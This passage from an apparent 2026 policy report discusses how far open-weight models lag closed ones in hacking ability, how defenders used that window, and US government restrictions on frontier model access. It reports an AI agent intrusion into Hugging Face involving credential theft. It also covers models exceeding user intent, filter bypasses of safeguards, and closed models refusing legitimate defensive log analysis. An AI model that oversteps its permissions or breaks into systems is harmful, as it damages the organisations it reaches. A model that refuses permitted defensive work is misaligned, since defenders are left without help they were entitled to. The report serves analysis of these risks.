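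AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not measure the lag in biology or any other subject. AISI also warned that the past lag does not predict the next one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and nobody knew whether open models would soon repeat them.

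### Did Mythos-level hacking arrive on time?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model would match it between early August and early November. With the longer lag of 2025, that would happen between October 2026 and February 2027.

Some people expected other developers to take longer to match Mythos. Anthropic thought many other companies would develop similar models within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. In the same article, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said Mythos stood out for its ability to turn a suspected flaw into a working exploit, and that no open-weight model came close.

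The first serious candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched on 16 July, with the weights to follow by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it a score of 32% on ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did.

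Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6 and well short of the 28.5 averaged by the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview in April. So within four months an open-weight model could also complete the attack, though much less reliably. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

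The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for the model's uneven results. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its outputs would contain few examples of advanced hacking to copy. If this is right, filters stop some misuse directly and also lengthen the preparation window. But the explanation is speculative, and another Chinese developer had a model with much stronger exploit skills within weeks.

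That model was GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights therefore became public about 20 weeks after Mythos Preview was announced, near the early end of the predicted period.

Anthropic's researchers compared GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview and concluded that the head start was over (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against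 Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Other measures make the lag look longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but that closed models had begun the same progression eight months earlier with GPT-5.2.

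| Measure | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

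Irregular also found a problem that could distort some of these comparisons. When it hid flaws in open-source code for GLM-5.3 to find, the model used code it had memorized in training in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined. Closed models do this too, so a test built on familiar code may exaggerate how well any model finds flaws in software it has never seen.

Open-weight models most likely gained the most worrying part of Mythos Preview's ability, building exploits, in late August, while still trailing it in other kinds of hacking. Defenders who had planned around the 2025 lag would have expected at least another month to prepare.

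Anthropic's restriction did not create all of that time, because Z.ai would have needed months to build GLM-5.3 anyway. But if Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers would have had an unguarded model of this kind 20 weeks sooner. Holding the model back gains less when compared with offering it as a public service with filters. Nobody has measured that smaller gain, which depends on how many attackers would have got past the filters.

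### How defenders used the time

A head start helps only if somebody finds a flaw, fixes it and gets the fix installed before attackers have an equivalent model. Suppose a hospital's software supplier gets early access to a model on day 0. The supplier finds a flaw on day 30 and publishes a fix on day 90, and the hospital installs it on day 150. If an equivalent open model appears on day 143, as GLM-5.3 did, the hospital is exposed for a week to anyone who downloads the model. With a lag of four months, it would be exposed for four weeks. With a lag of seven months, the fix would be installed two months before the open model appeared.

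The best real example so far is the discovery of two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Lee recounts in *PHP vulnerabilities* that the security company Wiz found them in August with the help of frontier models, and that another firm, working with OpenAI, found them independently. The flaws were more than a decade old and let an attacker run code on other people's servers. PHP's maintainers prepared a fix in private and released it on 21 October. Lee considers this the defenders' most significant victory of the AI era.

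The gain was narrow, because attackers could download GLM-5.3 for most of the two months between the discovery and the fix. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, Amazon recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before they became public. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* adds that details leaked more than 12 hours before the fix was due. One group of attackers later took over 24 firewalls, two of which belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' systems, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

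Successful attacks still seem to have been much rarer than attempts, partly because an exploit for these flaws has to be adapted to each target. In Hacktron's tests, frontier models adapted the exploit in hours and the open models never managed to. So closed models still had a useful lead on at least one difficult task in October.

Ordinary updates are a harder problem, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2020 the security company Mandiant examined 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after disclosure and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. By June 2026 exploitation was much faster. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help.

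Open-weight models soon followed. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes giving GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built a web page that could read files from any visitor's computer, and the attack worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had first spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so a criminal starting from nothing would have paid more. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed.

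The same researchers spent about $100,000 attacking Chrome and failed. But Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known Chrome flaws into a working exploit for out-of-date copies of the browser. This cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of human attention.

A preparation window therefore helps most with old flaws, which stay fixed once people install the update. It does little about the gap between each new fix and its installation, which recurs every week for as long as attackers have a capable model. Firefox and Chrome already update weekly, but Ament and colleagues think even that may be too slow. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship.

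Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that the head start mattered much. In early October he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. At the end of the month, after the PHP flaws and several other serious ones had come to light within days, he returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it.

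GLM-5.3 came out after Glasswing's partners had spent months finding and fixing software flaws. If an equally capable open model had come out in April, the software would not have had those fixes. The lack of a catastrophe in September is good evidence against predictions of an immediate one, but it can't show that the months of work were unnecessary.

### Who gains from wide access

The companies behind the July open letter say that open weights help defenders. As quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". Amodei, writing on Anthropic's website days later, rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers and thought the opposite at least as likely.

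The break-in at Hugging Face that month gave the letter's supporters a strong example. OpenAI's agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of Hugging Face's computers over a weekend. Staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried closed models, but their requests were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

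Fortune (2026) later reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, and that they had refused a large part of the work. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to finish in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Because it ran the model on its own servers, the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

This is good evidence that filters can harm defenders, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the closed frontier and could not build a complete exploit on ExploitBench, yet it was good enough to read the logs. Hugging Face would have done just as well if every developer had delayed releasing open weights by several months.

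The intruders were closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than open-weight ones. Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises having a capable model vetted and ready to run on one's own machines before an attack.

Vetted access could solve part of the problem, since an approved security team would meet fewer refusals, but the team has to apply beforehand. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier is slow when intruders need only a weekend. A small firm that never anticipated such an attack will probably not have approved access when it happens, but it can download an open model the same night.

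The balance also depends on who can act on what a model finds. Mozilla can send a fix to all Firefox users within days, so Mozilla's access to a capable model protects millions of people. A clinic with no security staff gains little from the same model, while a criminal who wants to attack the clinic may gain a lot. Wide access probably helps large software companies on balance and hurts organisations that are slow to update, at least for the first few months.

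### Why biology is different

Amodei's main example of a danger that favours attackers is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defenders would need years to respond even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid vaccines into production.

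Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was a record, but it is still longer than a window of 4 to 7 months, and most of the world waited longer still. Defenders also can't make a vaccine for a pathogen that nobody has designed yet, whereas Wiz could look for flaws in PHP because the code already existed.

Some biological defences are quicker. A few months' warning would help companies that sell synthetic DNA tighten their checks on customers, and would at least let governments start stockpiling masks or improving their monitoring of disease. For most other biological defences, holding back a model only postpones the danger. The delay still has some value, but unlike the repair of a flaw in PHP, it stops helping once an equivalent open model appears.

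A fixed delay before publication suits cyber capabilities better than biological ones. A developer might reasonably publish a model skilled at hacking once the main software suppliers had patched their products. For a model that gives real help with pandemic weapons, publication may never become safe, and keeping the dangerous knowledge out of the weights would be more useful than waiting.

All this assumes that models give attackers substantial help with biology, and there is still little evidence on whether they do. The laboratory trial with 153 novices neither established a large benefit nor ruled one out. Nobody has published estimates of the lag for biology comparable to AISI's figures for hacking, so the length of the preparation window for biology is unknown.

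### Data that would settle it

For cyberattacks, the most useful record would give four dates for each serious flaw that a restricted model finds: when it was found, when a fix came out, when most users had installed the fix, and when the first attack happened. Developers could then count how many flaws defenders had closed before an open model could exploit them. Existing figures cover only part of this. For example, Anthropic's count of flaws that open-source maintainers had patched covers the release of fixes, but not when most users had installed them. The US government's cybersecurity agency keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which helps establish when the first attacks happened.

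A short delay before publishing weights does a lot of good if most users install fixes well within four months. If many take a year, the same delay mainly protects people who were already well defended, and the money would be better spent on faster updates.

Data on actual misuse is harder to get. Companies can see how people use the models they host. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Nobody keeps a record of how people use a downloaded model on a private computer, so a simple count of known cases will make closed models look more misused than open ones.

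To test whether open weights are helping criminals, researchers could compare attacks on software that GLM-5.3 can break in the laboratory with attacks on software that it cannot. If the weights are helping, attacks on the first group should have risen faster since the release. This would be a better test than counting all attacks before and after August 2026, because defenders were also disclosing far more flaws by then, and each disclosure leads to more attacks. Researchers could start with Firefox and Chrome, but they would need many more pairs because the two browsers differ in other ways.

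This approach won't work for biology, because attacks are rare. Suppose the world could expect one serious biological attack every ten years, and open models doubled the rate. The chance of a year without an attack would fall only from about 90% to 82%. Several years without an attack would therefore provide little evidence about whether the rate had changed, and people would have died by the time the record was clear. Larger laboratory trials, repeated with newer models, could provide evidence sooner, as could drills to measure how quickly a country can detect an outbreak and produce a countermeasure.

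## What happened when the US government controlled access in 2026

How much a delay helps defenders depends partly on who gets the model in the meantime. American developers mostly decided this themselves until June 2026, when the US government began to intervene. It announced a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another. These interventions are the best evidence so far of what happens when officials decide who gets a frontier model, although the officials were still working out their procedure.

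### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after a planned signing was called off. According to an article in Lawfare, that signing was cancelled hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders. Opponents of the draft feared that it would slow American companies in their race with China, and that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. The version Trump signed cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

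Section 3 of the order, which the government published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the scheme.

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
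3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model does qualify, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

If a developer planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 April, the government could test it from 2 March, 30 days earlier. Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the banks get the model, although Breaking Defense (2026) described them as running up to publication. The order does not set a date for the public release, so the banks could have the model a week or a year before the public does.

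Developers can decline all of this, and the order states that nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. But Breaking Defense points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. A company could keep an unreleased model from the agency, but the agency could presumably test it once it was on sale.

The scheme covers much less than the EU Code or most developers' own frameworks, because it considers only cyber capability. Heron, the imaginary model that helps novices make pathogens, would not be a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, adds that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find a problem. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal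 systems could attract attackers.

Companies would have little chance to challenge a designation. The NSA shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never see the score that put its model over the threshold. Under its last section, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. This would matter little if companies could ignore a designation without consequences.

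OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the order. Sam Altman wrote that it "gets the balance right", and within days OpenAI promised the government early access to its covered models. An article in Tech Policy Press criticized the order for putting an intelligence agency in charge of tests whose results the public might never learn.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government acted long before the NSA's benchmark was due on 1 August. On the evening of 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality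 in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

#### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The fear was reasonable, because only filters kept Fable 5 users from reaching the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

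The immediate cause was a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of those filters. According to an unnamed White House official quoted by Politico, the administration turned to export controls only after "begging" Anthropic "for hours" to cooperate. Anthropic has described the order as a misunderstanding. There is no public record of those discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request.

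The government can also argue that it had to act before it had complete evidence. A hosted model can go back online if the alarm proves false, whereas nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them.

#### The evidence for the jailbreak

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had described only a narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any jailbreak.

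Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but it had independent support. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, and the security expert Alex Stamos argued for lifting the ban in Hendrix's (2026) interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, thought the information the model had produced was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

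These arguments do not fully resolve the government's concern, because a technique that unlocks easy tasks might also unlock hard ones. Testing it on a difficult, unknown flaw would show whether it does. Anthropic says that none of the jailbreaks disclosed to it gave users anything specific to Mythos. Neither side has published a test of the Amazon technique on harder flaws.

Anthropic also warned that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, developers could release almost no models. The UK AI Security Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, which supports this warning. The Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which would have been a stronger reason for concern than the Amazon report. Nothing public suggests that Commerce relied on that work.

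#### A poor match between remedy and risk

The order restricted access by nationality, which does little to stop someone from using a jailbreak. An American criminal could have used the technique just as well as a foreign one, and a foreign intelligence officer could have claimed to be American. The order also cut off a hospital in France and the foreign engineers who might have helped Anthropic fix the problem.

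The jailbreak also can't explain the order against Mythos 5, which had no cyber filters to break. The worry about foreign militaries could explain it, but only if Commerce doubted the partners Anthropic had chosen or the security of their accounts.

Export-control law was an awkward way to control access to AI models because it usually applies to particular items or to defined uses, such as developing a weapon. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that foreigners using a hosted model have only potential access to answers it has not yet generated, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access does not count as releasing controlled technology. Commerce might have had a stronger legal basis if model weights were on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have added them.

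#### Restoration in two stages

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without an export licence to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Lutnick decided the safeguards were appropriate. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. So Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who the users were.

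Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to actively look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on how it would release current and future models. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

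The shutdown led to a better safeguard, a new Anthropic classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to The Free Press Journal. But Anthropic said that government testers at CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce had shut down a model whose safeguards another part of the department rated highly. Anthropic could probably have trained the classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, perhaps with cyber requests blocked more strictly for a few days.

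### GPT-5.6's limited preview

On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and began a preview for about 20 companies the next day.

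OpenAI's own rules did not require such a small group. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three versions of the model High in both cybersecurity and biology, a level at which the company's framework requires safeguards before release. None reached Critical, the level above. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the strongest version, found bugs in the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit by itself.

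There were still reasons for caution. Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly, and Sol was competitive with it on ExploitBench while writing only about a third as much text. OpenAI conceded that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave this as one reason for a phased release. But Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch until the government asked it to wait.

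OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It did not want this kind of government process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and people defending their systems. It complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release while officials worked out a repeatable process.

Accounts of the customer list also differed. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. An excluded company would need to know which was true to decide whether to complain to OpenAI or to the White House.

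CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would go on general release two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given a "green light", but a White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

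The preview delayed the public launch by 13 days. Experts can probe a model's filters in that time, but most organisations cannot fix much software. Whether the delay was worthwhile therefore depends mostly on what CAISI found, and neither the government nor the company announced a result when the restrictions ended.

Restricting customers also did not limit OpenAI's own use of the model. In July, OpenAI's agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into Hugging Face. The system card had already reported that the GPT-5.6 models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, though they rarely did so. Reviewing who may buy a model will not catch this kind of problem.

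### The evidence behind each decision

| Date | Decision | Test result cited | Who had seen it | Ways to contest it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None in detail; officials described a narrow jailbreak | Amazon and the government; Anthropic saw a demonstration | Private talks, or a difficult lawsuit |
| 25 June | Ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | None; the stated reason was security concerns | OpenAI published its own results and the government did not | OpenAI could refuse and risk an order like Anthropic's |
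| 26 June | Let approved organisations use Mythos 5 | An evaluation of diversion risks | The government | No published procedure for organisations left off the list |
| 30 June | Lift all controls on the two models | The new classifier's 99% block rate and CAISI's tests | Anthropic and CAISI; the public got a summary | No fixed limits on reimposing the controls |
| 7 July | End the restrictions on GPT-5.6 | CAISI's tests, with no result announced | The testers | No formal decision to challenge |

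The government gave the most detail about test results when it lifted a restriction and the least when it imposed one, although a company needs that detail most when a restriction is imposed. Anthropic could have answered a written claim that a certain technique let Fable 5 carry out a certain attack. It could say much less in response to a letter about possible foreign military use, because that possibility is nearly impossible to disprove.

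A lawsuit would have been hard to win quickly. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions under it from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency in court, so a company is left mainly with claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have had a decent argument that officials exceeded their powers, but a court could easily have taken longer than 19 days to hear it. Talking to Commerce was probably the sensible choice, but it meant that no judge examined the evidence.

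Anthropic had another reason to worry about how officials would use this freedom. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term usually reserved for foreign adversaries, and the two were still in court over it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that this history made it hard to tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against the second explanation, since OpenAI faced a restriction despite having much better relations with the government. But OpenAI was asked before launch, whereas Anthropic received an order that took its models away from existing customers.

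### The August framework

The voluntary framework required by the June order could have addressed many of these complaints. The administration reportedly finished it in early August, explained parts of it to companies in private meetings, and declined to publish it. The public has learned little about its terms except that it exempts open-weight models, a detail that leaked from one of those meetings.

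The framework was still secret in October. Outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The deadlines officials set on 3 December belong to the separate September Accord and concern internal controls and auditors, not release.

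Some secrecy is justified. If the NSA published the exact tasks in its benchmark, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses most worry the agency. But the government could publish the kind of ability that counts, the time limits, and the appeals process without revealing test questions. The Atlantic Council article similarly distinguishes technical details, which may need to stay classified, from the criteria that expose a company to restriction, which should be public.

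A second article in Tech Policy Press proposes using any threshold, public or classified, only as a first screen. Officials would then look at dangerous-capability tests, how widely the developer plans to release the model, and any training that changed the model afterwards. This is good advice, because a single cyber score doesn't measure a model's filters or show who its customers are. The June negotiations between the government and the companies were about those filters and customers.

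Because the framework's criteria are secret, outsiders also cannot check whether the government treats companies alike. They cannot tell whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, should have had a longer review than GPT-5.6, or a shorter one because its filters are better.

### Allied countries

The June directive treated allies and adversaries alike. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had announced that organisations in more than 15 countries would join Project Glasswing. The foreign organisations lost Mythos 5 but could keep using older models. The terms that ended the dispute reserved Mythos 5 for approved American organisations. A power company in an allied country could therefore face attackers with increasingly good models while its American counterpart had a better tool for finding security flaws.

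*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about access moving quietly out of open politics and into national security. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian newsletter, Reddy connects the same events to the worry that countries without their own frontier models cannot count on using anyone else's.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had excluded the Institute from pre-release testing. The Institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told Parliament that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg,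 according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

A senior American official defended the request by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before its partners got the models. This is the argument for vetted access, applied to countries instead of companies. It has some merit, because if American agencies find flaws in software that everyone uses, the fixes protect Britain too.

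But the Institute was asking to test the models, not to hand them to British companies. Its earlier work had led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. Giving the Institute access last slightly reduces the risk of a leak, but developers lose a second team that uses different methods. The policy was also less consistent than the official suggested. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The two accounts can both be true only if American testers had always gone first.

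The White House reversed the decision in October, according to reports summarised in Butcher's (2026) *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that the Institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November it tested Mythos 5.2 before release. Narayan avoided promising that this access would last, saying in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

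### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes the Trump administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one, because the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can have it. The order against Anthropic serves as an implicit threat to any company that turns down a "voluntary" request. Conner, who wrote the think tank's article, makes the same charge in the title of the October Lawfare article, so the two should count as one opinion.

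Between 12 and 30 June 2026, Anthropic needed a US government licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5. It got the requirement lifted by accepting conditions that include coordinating future releases, and the Commerce Department can reimpose the requirement.

OpenAI's reasons for limiting GPT-5.6 are less clear. It had no legal duty to do so, and it had offered the government early access to its models before the action against Anthropic, so fear cannot be the whole explanation. However, early access is a much smaller concession than limiting a launch to about 20 customers. Conner is probably right that the action against Anthropic, less than two weeks earlier, affected how OpenAI heard the request.

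The argument is weaker for the months since July. OpenAI and Anthropic have released several more capable models, and the best-documented request, in September, was about British testers, not public access. Officials and companies may now settle everything in private before launch, or the government may mostly look at the models and let them through. Because the framework is secret, it is hard to tell which is true, and the White House could largely resolve the question by publishing it.

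Calling the arrangement "licensing" can make it sound better than it was. An ordinary licence has published conditions, an application, a written decision and a way to appeal. In June the government could stop a release without any of these. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme without a basis in statute. An informal system avoids that problem because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

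The choice of partners raises the same difficulty. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but the order would not prevent it. R Street Institute's *What Ukraine’s Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access* raises a more everyday concern, that undefined discretion will concentrate the best tools among organisations that are already well equipped. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that should get help, and publishing the kinds of partner chosen would show whether they do.

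Most of the critics think the government should have some power to act. Anthropic wants it to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner accepts that the action against the two models may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, would add free-speech protections to any system that licenses weights, because it is unclear whether courts will treat weights as speech.

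The Atlantic Council article has the most detailed proposal for emergencies. CAISI would review models, and Commerce could restrict one only based on a written finding from CAISI. For a widely used model, the government would have to show broad, ongoing harm and tell the relevant congressional committees within 48 hours. The restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The article concedes that CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director, and that companies may stop sharing information with it if what they share can lead to a shutdown.

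These rules would very likely have prevented the June shutdown, since nobody had shown that Fable 5 was causing broad harm. They would also prevent a justified shutdown if officials learned of a working universal jailbreak before anyone had used it. Requiring evidence of serious and imminent danger, rather than harm already under way, would allow a shutdown in that case. Under that standard, Commerce would still have had to write down what the Amazon technique could do, and Anthropic could have responded within days by testing the technique on something harder.
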